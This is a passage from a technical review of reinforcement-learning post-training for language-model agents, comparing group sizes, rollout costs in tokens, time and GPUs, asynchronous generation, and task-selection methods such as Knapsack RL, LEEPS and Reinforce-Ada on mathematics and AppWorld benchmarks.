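| 4 billion | 47.0 | 49.5 (n = 64) | 2.5 | 4 times |
| 8 billion | 49.3 | 49.4 (n = 64) | 0.1 | 4 times |
| 14 billion | 56.0 | 59.6 (n = 64) | 3.6 | 4 times |

These runs start from groups of 16 instead of 8, which probably makes their gains smaller. Even so, a 16-point gain from four times as many rollouts is unusual, and agent tasks may benefit more from extra rollouts.

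Pu and colleagues attribute the drop at n = 8 to hard tasks that gave no signal. Their logs only partly support this. By step 90, the model trained with groups of 8 succeeded in 93% of its training rollouts, compared with 99.7% for the full recipe, so it had learned to solve nearly all of the training tasks, including many that must have been hard at first. The gap was larger on new tasks, where it solved 63% and the full recipe solved 80%. The run without the hardest tasks ended with lower entropy than the n = 8 run (0.093 compared with 0.156) but scored 10 points higher, so a loss of variety doesn't explain the gap either. With 32 attempts, the model may see more ways of solving each task, some of which transfer better to new tasks. Alternatively, the model trained with groups of 8 may have needed more training.

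### Whether the hardest tasks do harm

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025), an earlier paper on AppWorld, reports the opposite result, that adding tasks from the highest difficulty level hurt performance. Its method, LOOP, sampled six rollouts for each of 40 tasks per iteration. With enough sampling, the untrained model solved 87 of the 90 training tasks, so the hardest tasks were not impossible.

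Pu and colleagues blame the noisy signal from small groups, but that doesn't fit LOOP well. LOOP rewarded the fraction of tests passed, so six failures could still produce a gradient if some passed more tests than others. It also used the leave-one-out method, which doesn't inflate the advantage of a lone success. Partial credit may be a better explanation, because on a hard task, where full successes are rare, most of the gradient would come from differences between failures. This could reinforce approaches that pass a few tests but can't complete the task.

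The two projects also used different base models. LOOP trained Qwen2.5-32B, an older model that may have had lower success rates on these tasks than Qwen3-14B. The 6-point loss in Pu and colleagues' ablation also doesn't come entirely from the difficulty of the removed tasks, because removing them shrinks a training set of only 90. Removing the same number of easier tasks would have been a useful control.

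Cheng and colleagues' mathematics experiments support keeping hard problems in the training set, as long as the model also sees easier ones. When they trained only on problems the model had failed 128 times, it became much worse at problems it used to solve. Making half of the training set easy prevented most of this forgetting and only slightly reduced performance on the hard problems. *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* argues that hard problems matter most for improving reasoning and that GRPO gives them too little weight. Developers therefore have good reason to keep hard tasks that produce some successes, at least with pass-or-fail rewards.

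### Reconciling the two studies

Cheng and colleagues found that the best group size is smaller for hard problems than for easy ones, while Pu and colleagues recommend larger groups because of hard tasks. Part of the difference comes from the group sizes they tested. A group of 32 counts as large on AppWorld, but it is near the bottom of the range of 8 to 512 that Cheng and colleagues tested on hard problems. Pu and colleagues tried nothing above 32, so their results don't conflict with the finding that 512 is too many.

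The success rates also differ. All-fail groups soon disappeared from the AppWorld run, so the model could solve almost every task at least some of the time. At a success rate of 5%, going from 8 to 32 rollouts more than doubles the chance of an informative group. The hard mathematics set included many problems that the model had not solved once in 16 attempts. If the true rate is 0.1%, 32 rollouts give only a 3.2% chance of an informative group, and the extra rollouts would be more useful elsewhere.

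The best group size also depends on the metric. Both studies mainly compare average success rates, which favour moderate groups on hard problems. A developer who wants the model to solve as many new tasks as possible at least once, perhaps to collect solutions for later training, has a reason to use larger groups than those with the best averages.

The value of a large group also depends on how often training repeats each task. In the AppWorld run, the model attempted every task in all 90 steps. Even with groups of 8, it would attempt a task with a 1% success rate 720 times and almost certainly succeed at least once, so larger groups there mainly improve the quality of each update. Repetition also limits the useful group size. When Cheng and colleagues cut the easy training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size fell from 512 to 256, and larger groups led to overfitting.

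The software-repair run used slightly more rollouts, about 266,000, but spread them over 5,639 tasks and visited each about three times. Each task got around 47 attempts, so a task with a 1% success rate had a 38% chance of producing at least one success. Doubling the group size to 32 would raise that chance to 61% but require twice as many rollouts. When a run makes few passes through a large task set, the group size largely determines which hard tasks ever contribute to training.

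## What rollouts cost in tokens, time and machines

The number of rollouts is only a rough measure of the time and compute that training takes, because one rollout may finish in seconds while another runs for an hour. In each training step, the system also has to check the rollouts, update the model, and copy the new weights to the machines that generate the next batch.

### Where the time goes

Generating rollouts usually takes most of the time in a training step. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of 80 methods, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 70% to over 90%. In their own runs, the share was 49% with fairly short responses and 58% with longer reasoning. *BatchGen* (2026) puts it at 60 to 80%, and *SortedRL* (2026) at up to 70% when responses can reach 16,000 tokens. In *TAILROLL* (2026),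 with a similar limit, rollouts took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in an average step, or 62%.

Generation is slow even though it needs less arithmetic per token than training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts 2 operations per model parameter for each generated token and 6 for each token of ordinary training. But a model writes a rollout one token at a time, and the processor must read the model's weights from memory for every token. An update can process all the tokens of a finished rollout at once, so each read of the weights is shared across thousands of tokens.

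How time divides between generation and the update depends on rollout length. In *Libra* (2026), going from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens raised generation time from 30 to 2,850 seconds but update time only from 135 to 527 seconds, so generation's share of their combined time rose from 18% to 84%. The split can also shift during a run. In one agent run, the average length grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens, and generation gradually came to take longer than the update.

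When outputs are short, updating the model can take longer than generating rollouts. In the tool-calling experiments of Liu and colleagues, the update took three to five times as long as generation. The model wrote little at each step, and the training code split every trajectory into separate single-step examples, so it probably processed much of the same context repeatedly.

### What agents add

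Agents also need an environment to act in, and setting it up takes time. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed the training of an 8-billion-parameter model on software repair, where each rollout runs in its own container with an isolated copy of a code repository and its tools. A training step took 366 seconds on average. Generation took 54% of that time, the model update 23%, starting the containers 15%, and other overheads the rest.

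When containers timed out, the average step time rose to 513 seconds, and starting containers took 78% of the rollout time. Most of the delay came from downloading container images over a crowded network and launching many containers on the same machines. In a later production run, long start-up failures affected 7 of 60 training steps. Storing copies of the images closer to the machines raised the start-up success rate above 99.99%, so better engineering can remove much of this delay.

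The number of turns also affects which hardware is cheapest, so the same number of tokens can cost quite different amounts. After each turn, the model must process the environment's reply before writing again, and this processing takes more arithmetic and less memory traffic than writing does. Gao and colleagues compared two sets of Nvidia processors that cost about the same. On a game lasting 20 to 100 turns, the set with more computing power took as little as 53% as long as the other. On mathematics with fewer than five turns, the set with more memory bandwidth took 49 to 79% as long as the other.

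Checking a result takes few computing resources when a program compares two numbers, but it can take many when another language model judges the result. Gao and colleagues reserved 4 of 32 processors for a judge and found them busy only 7.4% of the time. In a separate test with 16 processors, they moved the judge to a shared service and used the freed processors for generation, which cut rollout time from 158 to 77 seconds.

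Crashes waste the time already spent on a rollout, and scoring them as failures can also distort filtering. Suppose a model always solves a task, but 5% of its rollouts crash and score 0. In a group of 16, at least one rollout will crash 56% of the time. DAPO's filter would keep such a group as informative. If only one rollout crashes, it gets an advantage of −3.87, so the update makes all of its sound steps less likely. Pu and colleagues prevent this by dropping crashes before computing advantages. *Orchard* (2026) similarly accounts for sandbox failures and cut-off rollouts when it assembles groups for software agents.

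### One method measured in different ways

Suppose an ordinary method reaches a given accuracy in 200 steps of 1,000 rollouts each. A filtering method reaches the same accuracy in 100 steps, but it generates 3,000 rollouts per step and trains on 1,000 of them. Each step of the ordinary method takes 8 minutes of generation and 2 minutes of updating on 64 GPUs, and the average rollout has 10,000 tokens.

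| Measure | Ordinary | Filtering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Rollouts | 200,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 |
| Tokens generated | 2 billion | 3 billion | 1.5 |
| Hours, if the extra rollouts fit into idle capacity | 33 | 17 | 0.5 |
| Hours, if the GPUs are already full | 33 | 43 | 1.3 |
| GPU-hours, if the GPUs are already full | 2,133 | 2,773 | 1.3 |
| GPU-hours, if filtering uses 192 GPUs to finish in 17 hours | 2,133 | 3,200 | 1.5 |

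The filtering method halves the cost or raises it by 50%, depending on the row. The last row assumes that the update doesn't get faster with more GPUs. A developer who needs results quickly might still choose that option, but one with a fixed budget would not.

When the GPUs are full, the comparison depends on the time g to generate an ordinary batch and the time u for one update. Filtering's 100 steps take 100 × (3g + u) and the ordinary method's 200 steps take 200 × (g + u), so filtering is faster only if g is less than u. With the timings from *Libra*, filtering would take 32% less time at 1,000 tokens per response and 34% more at 32,000.

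Extra sampling can still slow training overall, even when the update takes a long time. Liu and colleagues found that dynamic sampling significantly lengthened their tool-calling runs. With about 20% of prompts informative, filling a batch takes five times as many rollouts. If the update takes four times as long as generating one batch, each step takes 9 units of time instead of 5. Dynamic sampling would then have to cut the number of steps by 44% to keep the total training time the same.

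Published speedups rarely give enough information to compare methods fully. Of the 80 methods in the survey, 50 report only faster execution, 17 report only less work for the same learning, and 12 report both. Speedups also depend on the baseline. Gholipour and colleagues report that one system was 1.12 to 2.12 times as fast as a common open-source library, but only 1.06 to 1.41 times as fast as a baseline built by its own developers. They recommend reporting the GPU-hours needed to reach a given accuracy. This is probably the best single measure for comparing methods on the same hardware, though it leaves out the machines that run the environments.

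In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) recommends also reporting what share of the computation goes to rollouts, updates and reward models. A developer could use that breakdown to estimate how much computation and time a method would need on a task with longer responses or a slower checker.

### When discarding rollouts pays

A discarded rollout costs its full generation time but saves its share of the update. If a fraction c of groups is informative, and update time is proportional to the number of rollouts, dropping the rest reduces the time for a batch from g + u to g + c·u. The time relative to training on every group is therefore:

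| Workload | Update's share of the step | Half of groups informative | One fifth informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, with the update taking four times as long as generation | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| Software repair in *RollArt* | 23% | 89% | 82% |
| 32,000-token responses in *Libra* | 16% | 92% | 88% |

Filtering out uninformative groups after generation saves compute with almost no loss in learning, because the model still learns from the same informative groups. The saving depends on how much of the total compute goes to the update. Refilling the batch with new rollouts, as DAPO does, uses up part or all of it. On long agent tasks, generation takes most of the compute, so filtering afterward can't save much. Saving more requires avoiding the useless rollouts before they are generated.

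Liu and colleagues generated a full group of rollouts but trained only on those with the highest and lowest rewards. With pass-or-fail rewards, this means training on equal numbers of successes and failures where possible. They also skipped recently solved prompts. Together, the two methods reached comparable accuracy 1.7 times as fast on single tool calls and 2.6 times as fast on tasks with several turns.

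*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a speedup of about 50% from a similar approach, which updates the model on an average of 4.6 rollouts per task instead of 16. Part of the speedup comes from using fewer rollouts in the update, and part comes from ending the search on a hard task once it finds a success.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

Stragglers are the slow rollouts that hold up the update in a synchronous system. In *Heddle*'s (2026) test with coding agents, the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median, because both the amount of text and the time spent running tools varied widely. In the production run that Gao and colleagues describe, the longest response in every step was more than five times the average length, and the largest number of turns was more than 40 times the average.

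Larger groups are more likely to be held up by a slow rollout. GRPO can't compute an advantage until the whole group has been scored, so *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system, schedules, stores and discards rollouts by group. If 5% of rollouts are very slow, the chance that a group contains at least one of them is 34% for a group of 8 and 81% for a group of 32.

Some remedies speed up the slowest rollouts without dropping any. *BatchGen* cut rollout time by 5 to 10% by spreading the last few long responses over idle processors and using lower-precision arithmetic for them. *TAILROLL* cut rollout time by 34% in the run with the 16,000-token limit, but the whole step became only 22% shorter because the other phases took as long as before.

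### Asynchronous generation

An asynchronous system generates and trains at the same time on separate processors. In *RollArt*, one cycle goes as follows:

1. The trainer waits until a buffer holds enough finished rollouts for a batch.
2. Generation pauses while its machines load the latest weights.
3. Unfinished rollouts continue under the new weights.
4. Meanwhile, the trainer updates the model on the finished batch.

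The drawback is that the model has changed by the time the trainer uses a rollout, so training is partly off-policy. *RollArt* limits how stale the data can get by aborting any rollout that started more than a set number of model versions ago.

With a limit of one version, *RollArt* trained a 32-billion-parameter model about twice as fast as a synchronous baseline. It also used a cheaper mix of processors suited to the different tasks, so asynchrony doesn't explain the whole gain. A simpler asynchronous baseline without this mix was about 1.5 times as fast as the synchronous one. Raising the limit to two versions helped at first but slowed progress later. With limits of up to six versions, each step was at most 1.22 times as fast as with a limit of one.

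These results suggest that training on data one version old does little harm. Pu and colleagues saw a 17-point drop with two updates per batch, but this isn't strong evidence to the contrary because stale data was only one possible cause. Gholipour and colleagues note that most systems report results at only one age limit, although one method stayed stable with data up to 128 updates old by adjusting the learning rate. The safe limit for long agent tasks with rare successes is therefore still uncertain. Asynchrony would help these tasks most, but a few bad updates could erase what the model learned from its only success.

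Running generation and the update in parallel can remove the update's time from a step, but it can't make generation faster. If generation takes eight times as long as the update, overlapping them shortens a step from 9 units to 8, or by 11%. Larger gains require not waiting for the slowest rollouts. Even then, the trainer may often be idle. In the 3,000-GPU production run, which had five generation processors for every training processor, the trainer spent up to 62% of a step waiting for enough rollouts.

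### Partial rollouts and early stopping

A partial rollout pauses when the system has enough data for an update and resumes in a later step. Gholipour and colleagues describe how Moonshot used this approach to train Kimi k1.5 with contexts of 128,000 tokens. The system saves the unfinished text, so after the rollout resumes, only the newest part comes from the current model. The loss can leave out the older parts to avoid treating them as fresh data, but the model then learns from less of the rollout. The system also has to keep an agent's container open during the pause, or save and restore its state.

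A system can also start more rollouts than it needs and stop the rest once enough have finished. Gao and colleagues used this method to make generation up to 1.62 times as fast on mathematics with tools. Short rollouts usually finish first, so the method also favors them.

Keeping only the first rollouts to finish can remove almost all of the successes on a hard task. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed, each success takes ten minutes, and each failure ends after two. If the system starts 8 rollouts and waits for all of them, the group contains at least one success 57% of the time. If it starts 12 and keeps the first 8 to finish, those 8 include a success only when at least 5 of the 12 succeed, because failures finish first. That happens 0.4% of the time.

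The bias reverses when failed agents tend to continue to the step limit, because the first rollouts to finish then include too many successes. The task looks easier than it is, and a group with mixed results may appear to be all successes. Taking the first complete groups in a batch similarly favours tasks with short rollouts. An age limit on asynchronous data can also favour short rollouts, since the longest ones are the most likely to expire.

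Another option is to begin training with a short token limit and raise it later. Gholipour and colleagues report that DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, used limits of 8,000, 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens. Its training took about 3,800 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 at the full length throughout. A short limit saves compute only while the model can solve tasks within it, so an agent that needs 40 turns to succeed would receive no reward in the early stages.

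### What developers of large models disclose

The most detailed public account of resource use covers Olmo 3, a family of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the total. This figure includes failed runs and experiments, which made up 91 to 93% of the reinforcement-learning compute. In the final runs alone, all the training specific to the chat and reasoning versions, including reinforcement learning, took about 8% of GPU-hours.

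The 17% also leaves out 4.9 million hours on older processors at a supercomputer. The developers used that time to generate training data and to find prompts that the model already solved too often to learn from. The reinforcement-learning total therefore omits some of the compute used for filtering.

For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about eight times as long as the corresponding updates. The training processors were idle about 75% of the time, even though the system was asynchronous. Generation used 87% of the energy in the model's post-training.

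*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a much larger model, with 375 billion parameters, for which reinforcement learning took 4.7 of the 13.3 days of post-training. These figures measure elapsed time rather than compute, because the developers trained separate versions for five kinds of task in parallel and then merged them. They also released their training logs and code, so researchers can check details that may be missing from the report.

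In their production run, Gao and colleagues trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 GPUs for a week. For this run, they report response lengths, numbers of turns and how they divided the processors, but not the group size or the share of rollouts that filtering removed. Their smaller experiments used groups of 8.

Moonshot used a total of 51 million sandboxes for Kimi K3's agent training, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's newsletter article about the model's technical report. If each sandbox hosted one rollout, that would be almost 200 times as many rollouts as in Pu and colleagues' AppWorld run. This is only a rough indication of scale, because a sandbox could host several rollouts or none that finished.

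Reports on earlier Kimi models mention agent runs of 1,500 coordinated steps with up to 100 sub-agents, and of 4,000 steps with up to 300. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that these figures describe the models in use and don't show that training rollouts were equally long. It found no comparable figures in other companies' reports, and no open academic method that reported training at such lengths. The tokens, time and machines needed for 50-turn runs may therefore be a poor guide to what the largest developers need per rollout.

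## Choosing which tasks receive attempts

GRPO gives every task in a batch the same number of attempts, regardless of how often the model solves it. DAPO does the same, then discards groups that provide no training signal. Other methods keep the same sampler but divide attempts unevenly among tasks. Some choose tasks before generating anything, some extend or stop sampling as results come in, and some choose among finished rollouts. Deciding early can save more compute, but it relies on a prediction. The evidence comes from mathematics and arithmetic puzzles, with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

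### Skipping tasks that look uninformative

GRESO, a 2025 method from Zheng and colleagues, chooses which tasks to skip before the model generates any attempts at them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), GRESO computes the probability of skipping each task from that task's past rewards. As long as the probability stays below 1, the task still comes up occasionally, so the model can return to it after improving.

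A separate history for each task is of little use until the model has tried that task several times. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train a small additional model, GPS, on the results of all tasks. It predicts a task's success rate from its text, even if the language model has never attempted it. GPS then picks tasks with predicted rates near 50%, favoring ones that differ from each other and from the previous batch.

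They tested several methods on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using about 40,000 competition problems. Accuracy is an average over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 1.5B accuracy | Hours | 7B accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 54.9% | 16 | 65.5% | 40 |
| GRESO | 55.2% | 27 | 65.8% | 53 |
| MoPPS | 55.4% | 17 | 65.9% | 42 |
| GPS | 56.5% | 16 | 67.4% | 49 |
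| Dynamic sampling | 56.5% | 30 | 67.0% | 77 |

GPS performed about as well as dynamic sampling with up to 69% fewer rollouts. Measured in training steps, it learned 1.4 to 2 times as fast as uniform sampling. It saved less time than this suggests, because the larger model produced longer responses under GPS. If both 7B runs had the same number of steps, each GPS step took about 23% longer, so needing 1.4 times fewer steps would cut training time by only about 12%. GRESO was faster than dynamic sampling but slower than uniform sampling, and it gained only 0.3 points. These GRESO figures come from the developers of a competing method, who may not have tuned GRESO as well as their own.

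MoPPS keeps a range of plausible success rates for each task, draws a random rate from that range, and picks the tasks whose draws are closest to medium difficulty. This is a form of Thompson sampling. Koyluoglu also used Thompson sampling and came within 0.2 points of DAPO with less than half the rollouts. Because the draws are random, tasks that have failed can still be picked. If every rate is equally plausible at first, a task that has failed eight times still has a 4% chance of drawing a rate above 30%. After 32 failures, the chance is below one in 100,000.

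### Prompt Replay

*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) selects tasks by their measured success rates, without a predictive model. After each step, it adds the tasks that the model solved in 25 to 75% of its attempts to a buffer. Up to three quarters of each later batch comes from this buffer, starting with the tasks closest to 50%. The model makes new attempts at each reused task, so training stays on-policy. A task must wait 10 steps between uses and leaves the buffer after 15 reuses, but it can still appear in the randomly sampled part of a batch.

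In tests on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, Prompt Replay raised accuracy faster at first than ordinary sampling did, but the lead didn't last. In two of the three experiments, the baseline ran for longer and levelled off about 2 points higher. Baroian and Berger suspect that they reused tasks too often and that the model overfitted. In one of the Qwen3-8B experiments, they had also doubled the number of processors generating rollouts, so generation was no longer the bottleneck and avoiding useless rollouts didn't speed up training. Prompt Replay is therefore most useful when the training run is short and generation is slow.

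### LEEPS step by step

Always reusing the most informative tasks can leave much of the training set untouched. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEEPS*, reserve part of each batch for tasks whose value is uncertain. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw a pool of candidate tasks larger than the batch.
2. Put the tasks whose latest group had mixed results into an exploit set. Put the rest into an explore set, including untried tasks and those whose latest attempts all failed or all succeeded.
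3. Check how often each set has recently produced informative groups, and divide the batch so that the expected share of informative groups is close to a target such as 90%.
4. Sample from the exploit set with weights a(1−a), where a is the task's latest success rate. The weight is highest at 50%.
5. Estimate the success rate of each task in the explore set from the results of similar tasks, and take the tasks with the highest scores.
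6. Generate eight rollouts for each chosen task and update the records.

If 95% of exploit groups and 45% of explore groups have recently been informative, the explore set supplies a tenth of the batch. LEEPS finds similar tasks for step 5 by comparing the language model's internal representations of the prompts. The score is (1 − 2|â − 0.5|) / √(m + 1), where â is the estimated success rate and m is the number of times LEEPS has already chosen the task. A task whose neighbours succeed half the time scores 1 if LEEPS has never chosen it and 0.5 if LEEPS has chosen it three times.

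A task stays in the explore set when all eight attempts at it fail. Its score can rise without any new attempts, because its estimate moves towards 50% as the model learns to solve similar tasks. This helps LEEPS return to tasks that have become solvable. It works less well for a cluster of hard tasks where every attempt fails. Their estimates are zero, so their scores are also zero, and step 5 takes only the tasks with the highest scores.

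Liang and colleagues compared LEEPS with other methods on six mathematics benchmarks. DPS, another method that selects tasks in advance, models how each task's results change during training.

| Method | 1.5B accuracy | Rollouts | Hours | 7B accuracy | Rollouts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0% | 573,000 | 6.8 | 45.2% | 369,000 | 12.1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 38.0% | 1,260,000 | 10.4 | 45.6% | 768,000 | 16.4 |
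| MoPPS | 38.0% | 573,000 | 7.0 | 45.8% | 369,000 | 12.7 |
| DPS | 38.2% | 573,000 | 7.0 | 45.8% | 369,000 | 12.7 |
| LEEPS | 39.2% | 573,000 | 6.8 | 47.5% | 369,000 | 12.1 |

All three selection methods did at least as well as dynamic sampling while using about half as many rollouts. But both models belong to the Qwen2.5-Math family, which is a poor testbed for comparing ways to choose tasks. When Baroian and Berger trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same 32 problems at every step, it did at least as well as when they used all 13,000. They connect this to earlier evidence that Qwen2.5 models can improve even with random rewards. If the choice of problems matters so little for these models, a lead of one or two points may not hold for other models.

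### Knapsack RL

The methods so far choose which tasks to attempt but give each one the same number of rollouts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, vary that number. In the classical knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the goal is to pack the most value into a bag that holds a limited weight. Here an item is a task with a particular number of rollouts n, which is also its cost. The value of the item is

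value(n, p) = [1 − p^n − (1−p)^n] × p(1−p)²

The first factor is signal coverage. The second is an estimate of how much one update would raise the success rate. Li and colleagues derive it from a model that chooses among fixed responses, with probability p on the correct one. Reinforcing that response raises its score by 1−p, and each unit of score raises its probability by about p(1−p), so the estimated gain is p(1−p)². This is largest at p = 1/3, and an update on a fairly hard task with p = 1/3 raises the success rate more than one on an easy task with p = 2/3.

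The allocator divides a fixed budget of rollouts among the tasks in the batch to maximize total value. Each task gets between 2 and 128 rollouts. A standard algorithm finds the best allocation in one or two seconds.

Suppose a batch has three tasks and a budget of 48 rollouts, and the allocator knows the true success rates:

| Success rate p | p(1−p)² | Uniform rollouts | Coverage | Knapsack rollouts | Coverage |
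|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 16 | >99.9% | 9 | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 16 | 56% | 37 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 16 | 1.6% | 2 | 0.2% |

The expected number of informative groups rises from 1.58 to 1.85, and the total value rises by 8%. The easiest task gets nine rollouts because a tenth would add only 0.00024 to the total, less than the 0.00036 added by the 37th rollout on the middle task. The hardest task drops from 16 rollouts to two. An extra rollout there adds about 0.000001, because a signal is unlikely and has little value under this formula.

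The formula probably undervalues hard tasks, because it sets the advantage of every success to 1. GRPO gives a lone success in a group of 37 an advantage of 6, which Li and colleagues cap at 5. They estimate p as the task's success rate in the previous pass through the training set, so a task with no recorded successes would have a value of zero. To avoid ignoring such tasks, they first set aside enough rollouts to give the other tasks a good chance of a signal, then share the rest among the unsolved ones.

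This fallback depends on having easy tasks to take rollouts from. In one of their examples, a batch has one unsolved task, one that the model solves 90% of the time and six that it always solves. The fallback raises the unsolved task's share from 2 to 29 of the 64 rollouts. It would do nothing in the three-task example above, because a 90% chance of a signal takes 5 rollouts on the first task and 45 on the second, which already exceeds the budget.

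Li and colleagues trained four models for 1,000 steps, with the same 2,048 rollouts per step as GRPO. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Knapsack RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.9% | 45.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.9% | 43.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 58.6% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.7% | 45.2% | 47.5% |

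The third gain may be only 0.6 points, because GRPO's individual benchmark scores for that model average about 61.3% when calculated in the same way as the other rows.

With half the rollouts, Knapsack RL reached 45.5% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about the same as GRPO with the full budget. The claim that Knapsack RL is equivalent to doubling compute rests on this result, which again comes from the Qwen2.5-Math family. With equal sampling on the same model, GRPO with dynamic sampling reached 46.2%. Combining dynamic sampling with Knapsack RL gave 46.5%, which was worse than Knapsack RL alone with the full budget, possibly because filling each batch left fewer updates.

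### Spreading the budget over the whole run

Knapsack RL has a fixed budget for each batch, so it can't save rollouts from an uninformative batch for a later one. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (Zong, Wang and Jiang, 2026) sets one budget for the entire run. Its method, CERO, assigns each task a value of 1 − exp(−η·q·N), where N is the total number of rollouts the task has received so far and q is the expected value of p(1−p) given the task's results. Each extra rollout adds less value than the one before, and η controls how quickly the returns diminish.

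When a task comes up, CERO compares the estimated value of another rollout with a threshold. If the value is higher, the task gets the maximum number of rollouts; otherwise, it gets none. The threshold rises when the run is using its budget too quickly and falls when it has rollouts to spare.

Average accuracy on four competition benchmarks was higher than with GRPO by 4.8 points for R1-Distill-1.5B, 6.0 for Qwen3-4B-Base, 3.3 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first three gains are larger than Knapsack RL's on the same models, but the two papers used different benchmarks.

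Zong and colleagues prove that CERO's allocation is close to the best possible over a long run, but only if each task's value stays fixed. In real training, a task's value changes as the model learns. An untried task starts with q = 0.167, and after 48 failures q falls to 0.019. If the model later becomes able to solve the task, those old failures still keep its priority low.

### Sampling until a signal appears

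Reinforce-Ada allocates attempts during generation, without predicting success rates. In its sequential version, the model attempts the tasks in rounds. A task stops receiving attempts once it has enough successes and failures or reaches a limit, which is 32 attempts in the main experiments. The update uses only four attempts per task, two successes and two failures where possible, but their advantages are calculated relative to the average reward of all the task's attempts. If only one of 32 attempts succeeds, that success gets an advantage of +0.97 and the three failures selected with it get −0.03 each, before any further weighting for difficulty.

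Xiong and colleagues report that Reinforce-Ada reached an average accuracy of 47.6% with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 45.9% for DAPO. GRPO reached 45.3% with groups of 4, 46.1% with groups of 8 and 47.3% with groups of 16. Reinforce-Ada used about 8 to 10 rollouts per task, so the fairest comparison is with GRPO in groups of 8, which it beat by 1.5 points. On three other models, it beat GRPO with groups of 4 by 1.1 to 1.3 points, but some of that gain probably comes from the extra rollouts.

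Each training step took 2.8 times as long as a GRPO step with groups of 4 on the 1.5B model, and 1.6 times as long on the 7B model. Part of the delay comes from waiting for the slowest rollout in each round. Some of the extra attempts also go to easy tasks. After about 300 steps, the number of rollouts rose again because the model had become so good at many tasks that it needed more attempts to produce a failure.

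Another version of Reinforce-Ada estimates success rates in advance and allocates rollouts in proportion to 1/√p. Without per-task limits, it would give the three tasks in the earlier example 2, 6 and 40 rollouts, almost the opposite of Knapsack RL's allocation. The expected number of informative groups would fall to 0.80, about half the number under uniform sampling. The allocations differ because the methods have different objectives. Reinforce-Ada is designed to raise the logarithm of the success rate, so going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%.

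The experiments provide little evidence about which goal is better for very hard tasks, because Xiong and colleagues first removed every problem the untrained model failed 16 times in a row. This filter would exclude 98% of tasks with a success rate of 0.1% and 44% of those with a rate of 5%.

### Stopping rollouts partway

Online pruning stops some attempts before they finish. In *Prune as You Generate*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict from an attempt's first 512 tokens whether it will succeed. Their system then stops about half of the 16 attempts at each task to leave a more even mix of successes and failures. It mostly stops likely failures on hard tasks and likely successes on easy ones.

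Average accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points over GRPO on four models, and training was 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast. With DAPO on Qwen3-1.7B, the gain was 3.0 points and training was 1.7 times as fast. Three of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so the accuracy gains are less certain than the time savings.

The network predicts the outcome correctly about 80% of the time, but this accuracy is hard to interpret without the success rate. In one Llama-3.2-1B run, only 14% of attempts succeeded, so always predicting failure would have been right 86% of the time. A comparison with random pruning is more informative. The method raised the share of successes among the remaining attempts from 14% to 23% on this model and from 32% to 40% on Qwen3-4B, though some of the increase may come from better learning rather than better pruning.

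When successes are rare, pruning can remove the only successful attempt. If the predictions were no better than chance for a task with a 5% success rate, keeping 8 of 16 attempts would lower signal coverage from 56% to 34%. Xu and colleagues didn't test agents. Early prediction is probably harder for them because the first 512 tokens of an average AppWorld attempt cover only about two turns.

### Choosing after generation

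PODS, another 2025 method, waits until every rollout has finished and then updates the model on the subset whose rewards vary the most. With pass-or-fail rewards, that subset is as close as possible to half successes and half failures, much like the selection Liu and colleagues used for tool calls. If a group of 32 contains three successes and the update uses eight rollouts, PODS keeps all three successes and five failures.

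Unlike online pruning, PODS can't lose a rare success through a wrong prediction, but it also doesn't reduce generation time. In the Qwen3-1.7B runs of Xu and colleagues, generation took 107 of the 188 seconds in a GRPO step. Halving the rollouts used in the rest of the step would save about 22% of the total time, while online pruning saved 40%. If all the attempts fail, every subset has the same rewards, so PODS has no basis for choosing among them.

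### Old estimates and very hard tasks

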